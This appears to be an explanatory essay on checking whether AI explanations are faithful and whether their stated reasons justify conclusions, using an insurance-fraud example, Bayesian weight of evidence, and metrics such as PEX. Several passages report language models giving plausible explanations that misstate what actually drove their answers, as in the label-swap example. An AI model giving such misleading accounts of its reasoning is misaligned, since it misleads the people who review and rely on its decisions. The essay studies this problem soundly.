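# Do an AI system's stated reasons justify its conclusion? Methods for checking

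## What it means for reasons to be enough

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. A large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, can write out an argument for a diagnosis or a legal opinion. Simpler scoring software can list the factors that raised or lowered a score. Such reasons can fail in two ways that people often confuse. They may be too weak to support the conclusion, or the system may have reached the conclusion mostly in some other way. A system can have either fault without the other, and the methods for finding them differ.

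A made-up but ordinary insurance claim shows the difference. A customer reports a burglary, and the insurer's AI system recommends sending the claim to fraud investigators for three reasons: the customer filed it two weeks after the policy began, has no receipts, and made another claim last year. The National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB) in the United States lists a loss soon after coverage starts and a loss at the same site within the preceding year among its fraud indicators. But it also lists having a receipt for every lost item, so the missing receipts may be weaker evidence of fraud than they seem.

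### Four questions about one explanation

Most claims handlers would find the three reasons convincing, which makes the explanation plausible. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, which here depends on whether the three facts actually produced the recommendation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned researchers not to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They argued that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, since anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction.

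*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a language model that was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the labels were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation would seem acceptable on its own, but neither mentions the position of the option, which seems to have decided the answer.

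A third property is output sufficiency, which means that the stated reasons alone are enough to make the model give the same output. The test for the burglary claim is to delete everything from the file except the three facts and run the system again. In research on explanations, "sufficiency" on its own usually means this property. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the usual measure, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced. It is the model's score for its original answer on the full input, minus its score for that answer when only the cited words remain. A difference near zero means that the cited words are enough for the model. The measure does not test whether they should be enough for a claims handler.

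Reasons are evidentially sufficient when, if true, they make the conclusion worth accepting at the standard of proof the decision requires. *Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023) distinguishes explanations from arguments. If someone finds nibbled cheese in the kitchen, a mouse would explain the cheese, and the cheese is an argument for a mouse. Similarly, fraud would explain the missing receipts, and the missing receipts are an argument, of some strength, for fraud. Hahn and Tešić also point out that a popular scheme for mapping arguments, by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, classes a statement as a reason simply because somebody offered it as one, so the scheme doesn't show whether the reason is good.

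A list of factors from an AI system does not by itself justify the system's conclusion. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that when software calculates how much each input contributed to a score, those contributions are not yet a legal or ethical justification. Philosophers describe this gap by distinguishing normative reasons, which count in favor of an act, from the motivating or explanatory reasons behind it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies that older distinction to AI.

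### How the answers come apart

Suppose the insurer's system has only one rule, which is to refer any claim that arrives on a Sunday. Its explanation, "this claim arrived on a Sunday", is faithful, and the date alone would reproduce the output, but the date is no reason to suspect anyone. Any handler would notice this, but the same fault is harder to spot when the rule uses a fact that seems relevant. If the system instead referred customers because they had claimed last year, the explanation "the customer claimed last year" would be just as faithful and would sound sensible. It might still be a weak reason for suspicion, since people on streets that flood tend to claim more than once.

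An explanation can be faithful even if the reasons it gives would not produce the output on their own. For example, a scoring system might accurately report that typing the form in capital letters added the last point a claim needed to reach the threshold. If the rest of the file were blank, the capital letters would leave the score far below that threshold.

Suppose a language model recommends referral because of the customer's postcode, but then writes that one photograph of the stolen camera carries the same sensor noise as a photograph from a claim under another name. If true, this is excellent evidence and the handler should act on it, although it played no part in the recommendation. If the model's output never depends on sensor noise, this fact alone would not reproduce the recommendation either. It may not even convince the handler. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato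 and colleagues, 2026) notes that plausibility depends on the reader's expertise, and the handler may never have heard of sensor noise. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a corresponding point about the reasoning that language models write out before answering, which can be a valid proof without being the computation that produced the answer. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition on which a justification explains why a decision is a good one, whether or not it does so by explaining how the decision came about.

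Output sufficiency can also hold on its own. If everything in a file except the line "customer called twice" is deleted, a system may still recommend referral, perhaps because the nearly empty files in its training data were mostly fraudulent. The line then passes the deletion test even if the system based its result for the full file on the customer's bank account. Similarly, Herrewijnen and colleagues report from earlier work that language models may still assign a sentiment to a text after testers have removed every word that expresses one.

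*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports a milder split. When the model Qwen2.5-7B explained its answers about Hindi text in English rather than Hindi, the passages it cited supported the answers better on their own, with a sufficiency score of 0.387 against 0.253 (higher is better). But removing those passages changed the output less (0.461 against 0.719), so they were a worse guide to what the model relied on.

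The three original reasons might also be merely plausible. The postcode may have caused the result, the three facts alone might leave the score low, and most customers who fit the description may be honest.

### When the reasons justify the conclusion

A handler cannot tell from the three reasons alone whether they justify a referral, because that also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, 10 of them fraudulent. The prior, which is the probability of fraud before anyone considers the stated reasons, is then 1%. If 6 of the 10 fraudulent claims and 30 of the 990 honest ones have all three features, then 6 of the 36 claims with those features are fraudulent, or about 17%. At an insurer where 100 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, the same rates give 60 fraudulent claims and about 27 honest ones with all three features, so about 69% of them are fraudulent. The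 strength of the features as evidence, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio, is the same at both insurers.

Whether 17% is enough depends on the threshold, the probability a conclusion must reach before acting on it is justified. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If acting on a false suspicion does harm *a* and failing to act on a true one does harm *b*, acting has the lower expected harm once the probability of fraud exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If letting a fraud through is nine times as bad as investigating an honest customer, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so 17% is enough to justify investigating. Refusing to pay can require a much higher probability. If turning away a real burglary victim is nine times as bad as paying a fraudster, the threshold is 90%, and the same three reasons fall far short of it.

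The law also sets different standards for different steps. The California Code of Regulations, title 10, section 2698.36, requires an insurer's fraud unit to investigate each credible referral, including automated ones. A referral counts as credible if it includes a "red flag", which the Code defines as facts that, singly or in combination, support an inference that someone may have committed fraud. *Referral of Suspected Insurance Fraud* requires more before the insurer passes a case on to the state's Fraud Division: facts that create a "reasonable belief", meaning an objective justification based on facts the insurer can articulate. The three reasons would probably be enough for an internal investigation in California, but might not be enough for a referral to the Fraud Division.

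An explanation can also leave out relevant evidence. Suppose the file contains a police report of a break-in, and that 20 of the 30 honest claims with the three features have such a report, compared with 1 of the 6 fraudulent ones. Then 1 in 21 claims with the three features and a police report is fraudulent. That is under 5%, below the 10% threshold for an investigation, although every stated reason is still true. A reviewer who weighs only the stated reasons is therefore relying on the system's selection of evidence.

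### Necessity, sufficiency and Pearl's two probabilities

A cause is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is sufficient if it is enough to bring the outcome about. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, gave each idea a precise probability. Write X = 1 when the cause is present and Y = 1 when the outcome occurs, and let Y(X=0) stand for the value Y would have taken had X been 0. Then:

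PN = P[ Y(X=0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 ]

PS = P[ Y(X=1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0 ]

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that both were in fact absent. In the missing receipts example, PN is the share of referred claims without receipts that the system would have let through had the customer attached some. PS is the share of claims with receipts that the system let through but would have referred had the receipts been missing. PS differs a little from the deletion test, which removes everything but the cited facts, because PS changes only one fact and whatever that fact affects.

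PN and PS can be far apart. In Pearl's firing-squad example, two perfect marksmen shoot a prisoner on their captain's order. Each shot has a PN of 0, because the other would have killed the prisoner anyway, and a PS of 1, because on a day with no order it alone would have been fatal. This is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough and removing any one changes nothing. In Pearl's data on leukemia deaths and nuclear-test fallout among children in Utah, PN is much higher than PS. If exposure never protected anyone and nothing else distorted the comparison, a child who died of leukemia after high exposure had about a 37.5% chance of surviving without it. The chance that high exposure would have killed a surviving child with low exposure was under 2 in 10,000.

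A good explanation usually needs some necessity and some sufficiency. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses the example of a fire that starts when someone strikes a match. The match and the oxygen in the room are equally necessary, but the match is much closer to sufficient, because oxygen is nearly always there and lit matches are not. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) applies the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) to reasoning problems for language models. For the numbers from 1 to 400, divisibility by 3 has a PN of 1 for divisibility by 6 and a PS of 0.5, since about half the numbers not already divisible by 3 are even.

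Neither value determines the other, and Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that counts of how often cause and outcome occur together cannot in general determine either one. Suppose a gambler bets heads on a fair coin and wins. Under the usual rules, betting tails would have lost. If the bookmaker instead paid out whenever the coin landed heads, whatever the bet, the win rates would be the same, but the bet would make no difference. Testers of an AI system have an advantage because they can edit a file and run the system again.

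The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) concern what produced a system's output. For the program that refers Sunday claims, both equal 1.

### Whether accurate systems need to give reasons

Someone has to accept or reject the burglary recommendation, and a convincing explanation can make a wrong recommendation harder to catch. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate a model's explanation of itself as an argument, regardless of how accurately it describes the model's workings. This requires a way to tell whether the argument is good.

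Some philosophers think it is unnecessary to check a system's reasons if the system is accurate enough. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case before disputing it. London argues that medicine has long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that preferring an explainable tool to a more accurate one leaves diseases undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable process justifies belief in its results. A good test score is not enough to meet their standard. A system that rated criminality from faces would fail however well it tested, because experts know that faces are not a reliable indicator of criminality. Krishnan adds that auditors can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without looking inside the model.

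The burglary case gives some support to this view. If 90% of the system's past referrals turned out to be fraud, the referral is strong evidence of fraud even when the three stated reasons are not. Weak reasons do not show that a conclusion is wrong. But the track record describes referrals on average, so it cannot tell a handler with an unusual file that includes the police report whether the system took that report into account.

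Buijsman's main reply is that people make the final decision, and they often use accurate advice badly. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who saw advice that was 86% accurate scored 53.9%, while those without it scored 55.5%. This was largely because participants kept their first answer 72% of the time when the advice disagreed with it. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, overreliance, among 181 professional recruiters, who put in less effort and did worse with an 85% accurate assistant than with a 75% accurate one. Buijsman concedes that explanations listing the important factors did little or nothing for performance in most studies, though in a few, explanations that made the advice easier to check reduced overreliance.

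His argument about appeals seems stronger. A customer can accept every fact in the file and still dispute what the insurer inferred from them, but to do so the customer needs to know the inference. Others, including Vredenburgh and Lazar, hold that people are owed reasons even where the outcomes would be identical, on grounds of self-advocacy or democratic legitimacy.

Buijsman grants that if an opaque system still gives better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes does not count against it. He would rather change what the system is used for. In a setup that Zerilli and colleagues describe, a health insurer's AI pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI assistance. A customer whose claim is rejected can then get the reasons from the employee who rejected it.

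## Measuring how much a reason raises the odds of a conclusion

A fact supports a conclusion if it is more likely to turn up when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Missing receipts are evidence of fraud if fraudulent claims lack receipts more often than honest ones do, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Code-breakers turned this idea into a practical scale during the Second World War, and researchers now use it to score AI systems' explanations.

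### From Bayes' rule to weight of evidence

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2, and a probability of 1/10 means odds of 1/9. Let H be a conclusion and E a reason for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, applies both to H and to its opposite:

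P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(E) and leaves a rule about odds:

final odds = [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ] × prior odds

The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, is the number by which the reason multiplies the odds. Its logarithm is called the weight of evidence. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, adding the weight of evidence to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the final odds.

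In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), the statistician I. J. Good argued for measuring the strength of evidence this way. In a trial, the strength should depend only on the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty and its probability if the accused is innocent. The final probability of guilt should then depend only on that strength and the prior probability. Any measure that meets both conditions must increase with the ratio of the first two probabilities, the likelihood ratio. If the weights of separate pieces of evidence should also add up, the measure must be the logarithm of that ratio. The increase in probability doesn't meet these conditions, because equal increases can require very different likelihood ratios. Going from 50% to 75% takes a ratio of 3, while going from 75% to 100% takes an infinite one.

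Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, wrote in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing called the base-10 unit a ban. The name came from Banbury, the town where printers made the sheets that the code-breakers used to record weights of evidence. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so the weight of evidence in decibans is 10 × log10 of the likelihood ratio. Doubling the odds takes about 3 decibans, and multiplying them by 10 takes exactly 10 decibans. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can sense.

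Weights can also be negative. In one of Good's examples, a die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded (3 decibans), and any other number multiplies them by 4/5 (about −1 deciban). A few throws can easily mislead. Assuming that weights follow a normal distribution, Good calculated that evidence expected to give a true hypothesis 16 decibans (multiplying its odds by 40) can have a one-in-six chance of giving it less than 4 (multiplying them by about 2.5).

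### The burglary claim in decibans

In the earlier burglary example, 60% of fraudulent claims and about 3% of honest ones had all three features, a combined ratio of about 20. An insurer may know only how common each feature is by itself, not how common the combination is. Suppose 5% of claims at another insurer are fraudulent. Of the fraudulent claims, 30% come within two weeks of the start of the policy, compared with 10% of honest ones, a ratio of 3. Missing receipts and a claim in the previous year each have a ratio of 2. If the three reasons are independent, in a sense explained below, the calculation is as follows.

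| | Ratio | Decibans | Probability of fraud so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasons | | −12.8 (prior odds of 1 to 19) | 5% |
| Policy two weeks old | 3 | +4.8 | 14% |
| No receipts | 2 | +3.0 | 24% |
| Claim last year | 2 | +3.0 | 39% |

Together the three reasons multiply the odds by 12, from 1/19 to 12/19, which is a probability of about 39%. This is well above the 10% threshold for an investigation in the earlier example, but below the 90% threshold for refusing to pay. A probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, and raising the odds from 1/19 to 9 takes a combined ratio of 9 × 19 = 171, or about 22 decibans, while the three reasons provide about 11.

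Readers can easily mistake a ratio of 12 for odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 92%, which would seem to justify refusing the claim. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes this mistake in criminal trials, where it amounts to assuming that guilt and innocence were equally likely before anyone heard the evidence. She recommends that forensic experts report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the judge or jury. An AI system could likewise report only the ratio and leave the prior to the claims handler.

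Now suppose that another conclusion has a probability of 90% before anyone gives a reason for it, and that the reasons have a combined ratio of 1. The probability is still 90% afterwards. Someone who needs 90% can accept the conclusion, but the reasons have contributed nothing. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, build this distinction into their definition of a sufficient reason. For a claim C, a reason R and a threshold t, they require:

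P(C | R) ≥ t > P(C)

The reason has to raise the claim's probability from below the threshold to at least the threshold. The three burglary reasons do this for an investigation, because they raise the probability from 5% to 39% and the threshold is 10%. A system that gives empty reasons for conclusions that were already probable will often be right, so testing only its accuracy will not reveal that its reasons are empty.

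These calculations assume that the stated facts are true. If the handler is only 80% sure that the receipts are missing, because the AI system may have overlooked an attachment, Godden and Zenker would average the probabilities of fraud with and without receipts, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose 60% of fraudulent claims and 30% of honest ones lack receipts. Starting from a 5% probability of fraud and ignoring the other reasons, the probability becomes 9.5% if the receipts are missing and 2.9% if they are there. The weighted average is 0.8 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 2.9%, or about 8.2%.

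### When two reasons are one fact

Suppose the system's third reason had instead been that the customer cannot document the purchases. This restates the missing receipts, so it has a ratio of 1 once the handler knows about them. The combined ratio is then 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the probability of fraud is 24%. A handler who counts the missing receipts twice still gets 39%.

Either figure would justify an investigation. But suppose the insurer is deciding whether to freeze the payment, and letting a fraud through would be twice as bad as making an honest customer wait. The threshold for freezing it is then a one-third probability of fraud, and the double counting changes the decision.

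The general rule for two reasons E and F is:

weight(E and F) = weight(E) + weight(F, given E)

The last term uses the likelihood ratio of F among cases where E is already known. It equals the ordinary weight of F if E and F are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. For the burglary claim, this means that a new policy makes missing receipts neither more nor less likely, both among fraudulent claims and among honest ones. This may well not hold, because honest customers with new policies have often just moved house, and people lose papers when they move. Missing receipts would then be weaker evidence against customers with new policies than against other customers.

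Facts can also be stronger evidence together than their separate weights suggest. If two customers each file a claim for a camera, the serial number on either claim alone is no evidence of fraud, but finding the same number on both claims is evidence of fraud.

Cuellar describes a false assumption of independence in the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died in similar circumstances. An expert witness took the chance of one sudden infant death, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is correct only if a first death in a family doesn't make a second more likely, but siblings share genes and a home, which can raise the risk for both.

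*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) deals with overlap by weighing each group of facts given everything else in a loan applicant's file. In its example, applicants who match this one in everything except revolving credit, such as card balances, have a 10% chance of default. Adding this applicant's revolving credit record raises the chance to 20%. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a ratio of 2.25, or about 3.5 decibans. A group of facts gets a weight near zero if the rest of the file already determines those facts.

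This removes paraphrases, but it can also remove the reason they repeat. If the file lists both "no receipts" and "cannot document purchases", each has a weight of zero given the other, although together they double the odds. To get the total right, a reviewer has to add the facts one at a time. The first of the two then counts for 3 decibans and the second for none, and the total is the same in either order.

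### Arguments as evidence

Philosophers and psychologists use the same arithmetic to judge ordinary arguments. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) distinguishes how convinced someone should be after hearing an argument from how much the argument should change their mind. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, since the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true, but it is useless because it does not change the probability any listener assigns to the conclusion. Two people with different priors can agree on how strong an argument is if they agree on its likelihood ratio.

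The approach also explains why arguments of the same form can differ in quality. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a poor argument partly because no available test would be likely to detect a ghost. "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed" has much the same form, but Hahn and Oaksford point out that it can be a good argument if the drug was properly tested. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007), a longer statement of the theory, treats the textbook fallacies generally as forms of argument whose strength depends on their content.

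The burglary system might also give "no sign of forced entry" as a reason for suspicion. If an inspector finds such signs at 90% of real burglaries and 5% of staged ones, the inspector finds none at 10% of real burglaries and 95% of staged ones, so finding none has a ratio of 95 to 10, or 9.5. If nobody inspected the house, the file would show no signs of forced entry whether the burglary was real or staged, so the ratio would be 1.

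The usual objection is that real arguments rarely come with agreed probabilities. Walton and Ennis, who study informal argument, complain that the method requires a precision nobody has. Hahn and Oaksford reply that people can use a coarse scale, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, or a range of values, and check whether the uncertainty affects the result. In the burglary claim, it often doesn't. If handlers agree only that the prior is between 2% and 10% and the combined ratio is between 6 and 24, the probability of fraud is between 11% and 73%, which is enough to justify investigating the claim but not refusing payment.

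The reply is less convincing when people disagree about what to count. Cuellar gives a murder case, with details changed, in which police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's yard that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. A shop had ordered 5 million zippers of that kind. The likelihood ratio depends on how many other pull tabs were in the state, which nobody knew. It is 3 if the guess is 10 million and 101 if the guess is 500 million. The final odds that the tab came from the jacket are 1 in 5 million either way, because a larger guess lowers the prior by as much as it raises the ratio. If a claims handler based the ratio on all insurance claims but the prior only on burglaries, these changes would no longer cancel out.

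A single total can also hide how much evidence there is. In a comment on Good's survey, the philosopher Seidenfeld recalled that the economist John Maynard Keynes had used "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence, whichever side it supports. A file with 20 decibans for fraud and 20 against has the same net weight as an empty file, but there is much more reason to look for further evidence when the file is empty. Some researchers avoid likelihood ratios and calculate strength from a graph of arguments that support and attack each other.

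### PEX: scoring a language model's explanation

Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed using weight of evidence to explain machine-learning predictions more as people explain things. One of them, Hal Daumé, later applied it to explanations that language models write themselves. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025), begin with an example in which GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is genuine and also why it is fake. Both explanations cite the review's very positive language. A reason that fits both answers equally well has a ratio of 1.

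Their measure is called Prediction-EXplanation consistency, or PEX. Let q be the question with the review, a the model's answer and e its explanation, and let M stand for the probabilities that the model assigns. The original formula is:

C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, not a) ]

To calculate the score, a tester tells the model that the review is, say, deceptive, asks for the main reasons, and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word of the explanation. The tester then repeats this for the same explanation after telling the model that the review is truthful. The score is positive if the explanation is more probable with the answer the model actually gave than with the other answer.

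Zhao and Daumé did not use this version in their experiments, because the probability of a whole passage is hard to estimate reliably and depends on its length. They used Bayes' rule to turn the formula around:

C′(e) = log [ M(a | q, e) / M(not a | q, e) ] − log [ M(a | q) / M(not a | q) ]

The tester now needs only the model's probabilities for the verdicts "truthful" and "deceptive", with and without the explanation in the prompt. The score is the log-odds of the original answer with the explanation minus its log-odds without it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the same subtraction to track how a model's forecasts change as it reads successive experimental results. The two PEX formulas are equal if the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule across differently worded prompts, but the probabilities are not guaranteed to do so.

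The experiments used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. Half the reviews in each set were truthful and half were deceptive. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Yi-1.5-9B, which anyone can download and which are very small by 2026 standards. Because Llama-2 and Mistral initially did little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, Zhao and Daumé first trained the models on labeled examples. This raised their F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, to 94% on the hotel reviews and 93% on the product reviews.

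Most of the explanations scored below zero, meaning they lowered the odds of the answer they were meant to support. The share was 85.6% for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent, and count an explanation as consistent only if it scores above 2.

They then trained the models to write explanations with higher PEX scores. Each model wrote 80 explanations for every review in the training set. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to train the model to favor explanations with high PEX scores over those with low ones. They also tested whether the new explanations were more faithful. An explanation that reveals how a model decides should make the model easier to predict, so they gave an untrained "student" copy of the model 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's verdicts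 and explanations. The student then had to predict the original model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing explanations.

| | Average PEX score, before → after | Student's F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 → −0.5 | 66.2 → 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 → 2.7 | 58.3 → 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 → 5.1 | 66.0 → 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 → −3.7 | 85.2 → 86.7 |
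| Llama-2, products | −4.4 → −1.8 | 89.2 → 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 → 0.1 | 75.5 → 85.2 |

The PEX scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. Zhao and Daumé also express the gains as 43% to 292%, but these percentages depend mostly on how close to zero a model started. Yi-1.5's 292% gain was a rise from 1.3 to 5.1. Three of the six averages were still negative after training. The student's F1 score rose by 1.5 to 9.7 points, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because the original models were right about most reviews. A student could get better at predicting their answers by learning what fake reviews look like.

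### What a PEX score depends on

In PEX, the model that wrote the explanation also scores it. If a model has wrongly learned that fake hotel reviews mention a spouse, "the reviewer mentions a husband" may get a high score as a reason to call a review fake. The score measures how far the explanation moves the model, but evidential sufficiency depends on how far it should move a well-informed reader. Even with a perfect judge, a fixed cut-off of 2 would not show that a reason is enough. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in machine learning, a score of 2 multiplies the odds of a conclusion by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 5% to only 28%.

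The explanations are also mostly about the review, which the model has already read. Repeating a fact from it would give an ideal reasoner no new evidence, just as the paraphrase of the missing receipts gives none. An accurate and relevant explanation could therefore deserve a score of zero, and a score far from zero may reflect how easily a repeated phrase influences the model.

High scores are even harder to reach when the model is already almost certain. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 99.99% from the review alone. To score 2, the explanation would have to raise this to nearly 99.999%. If adding the explanation instead lowers the probability to 99%, the score is about −4.6, which counts as inconsistent although the model is still almost certain. Zhao and Daumé trained the models to give verdicts on reviews without explanations, so including an explanation in the prompt may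 make them less certain regardless of its content. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text would show how much of the drop comes from lengthening the prompt rather than from what the explanation contains.

Some of the improvement from training may be leakage, where an explanation repeats the answer without supporting it. Zhao and Daumé print two pairs of explanations from before and after training. Both of the later explanations open with the verdict, for example "The review is truthful for the following reasons", and neither of the earlier ones does. This opening gives an obvious hint to a model that reads it before giving its own verdict.

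The models' prompts may also have lowered some scores. In one printed example, Mistral labeled a hotel review truthful partly because the guest recommended another hotel, and the explanation scored −2.7. Zhao and Daumé note that models often associate such comparisons with fake reviews. But the sample explanation in their prompt gives the same reason, in nearly the same words, for labeling a different review truthful, so Mistral may have copied it.

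The wording of the scoring prompt also affects how explanations rank. Zhao and Daumé ranked explanations under three wordings and found rank correlations that they describe as moderate to strong, though the lowest, for Mistral, was about 0.27. At that level, two wordings agree on which of two explanations is better only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. PEX also needs the model's output probabilities, so outsiders cannot calculate it for a system that returns only text.

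The negative scores are good evidence that these models' explanations often don't make the models more likely to give their own answers, but much weaker evidence that the reasons are bad. Zhao and Daumé treat a negative score as proof that an explanation is unfaithful, but the changed prompt could have caused the score.

### Weighing lists of important features

Many systems explain a prediction by listing the input features that mattered most. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) applied weight of evidence to LIME and SHAP, two widely used programs that produce such lists. They tested the hypothesis that a particular set of features is the important one. LIME samples at random, so its list can change from one run to the next.

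The method first treats each feature as equally likely to be important or not, which gives a set of two features a prior probability of 1/4. Testers then run the program many times on the same case and use the share of runs that pick exactly this set as the final probability. If 40 of 50 runs pick it, the odds rise by a factor of 12, from 1/3 to 4.

In one experiment, a model predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The hypothesis, taken from historical research, was that sex and passenger class mattered most. For 27 of 50 passengers, every LIME run picked exactly those two features, which gives an infinite weight. For the other 23, the weight was positive but finite. SHAP gives almost the same list of features every time. Its weight was plus infinity for 23 passengers and minus infinity for the other 27, because their lists always included some other feature. Conti and colleagues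 suggest that age may matter more for some passengers, so one explanation does not fit everyone.

They also built an artificial dataset in which three features carried the information and seven others were noisy mixtures of those three. When there was little noise, LIME's lists matched the features the model relied on much better than they matched the three informative features. LIME was therefore describing the model fairly well, and the model was relying on the mixtures. When no outside answer is available, Conti and colleagues use the program's own average list as the hypothesis and prove that the weight goes to infinity as the variation between runs disappears.

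That proof also shows the method's main weakness as a measure of evidence. If a program never varies, running it fifty times gives no more evidence than running it once, so counting the runs as infinite evidence is the same mistake as counting the missing receipts twice. The weights are better read as a measure of how reliably a program produces a given list of features. Even an infinite weight for sex and passenger class would show only that the program reliably names them, not that those two facts are enough to predict that a particular passenger died.

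## Testing whether premises support a conclusion in ordinary language

Few arguments come with likelihood ratios, so people usually judge an argument by reading it. Informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language, provides criteria for doing this. Since 2017, researchers have tried to automate the check for one criterion, whether the reasons are enough to support the conclusion. They first trained programs on student essays and later turned to language models.

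### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Formal logic tests whether a conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Most everyday arguments fail this test, including good ones. For example, many fraud indicators in a claim can be good evidence of fraud, but the customer might still be honest. Another approach is to look for known fallacies, and one textbook describes 61 types. But *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2017) points out that nobody knows whether such a list is complete, so an argument that avoids every fallacy on it may still be bad.

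They use three criteria from the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair instead. A premise is acceptable if it is a fact or undisputed common knowledge. It is relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. The premises are sufficient if together they provide enough evidence to accept or reject the conclusion. An argument that meets all three criteria is cogent. In the burglary claim, a handler who looks for an overlooked attachment is checking whether "no receipts" is acceptable. One who asks whether honest customers lack receipts just as often is checking whether it is relevant. Sufficiency concerns all three reasons together, so an irrelevant reason does no harm if the others are enough.

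Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, distinguish two kinds of sufficiency. Local sufficiency is Johnson and Blair's criterion. Global sufficiency also requires an adequate reply to foreseeable objections. Three annotators scored 304 arguments from debate websites. A majority of them gave the top score for global sufficiency to only one argument, and the top score for local sufficiency to 13.

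### Critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of argument, called schemes, and listed critical questions for testing the weak points of each. *TRACE* (2026) counts about sixty schemes and describes the support they give as provisional. It is reasonable to accept an argument that fits a scheme until one of the critical questions gets a bad answer.

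*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who argues that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr. Smith says it is unnecessary in May. This is an argument from expert opinion, and the critical questions for it include whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and what exactly Dr. Smith said. If Dr. Smith is an economist, the argument fails even though its premise is true.

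Citing "The customer has no receipts" as evidence of fraud is an argument from sign. A reviewer needs to know how often fraudulent claims lack receipts and what else could explain their absence, such as a recent house move. These questions are an informal way of asking for the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. If the answers are in neither the AI's explanation nor the file, the reviewer knows what support is missing and what to look up.

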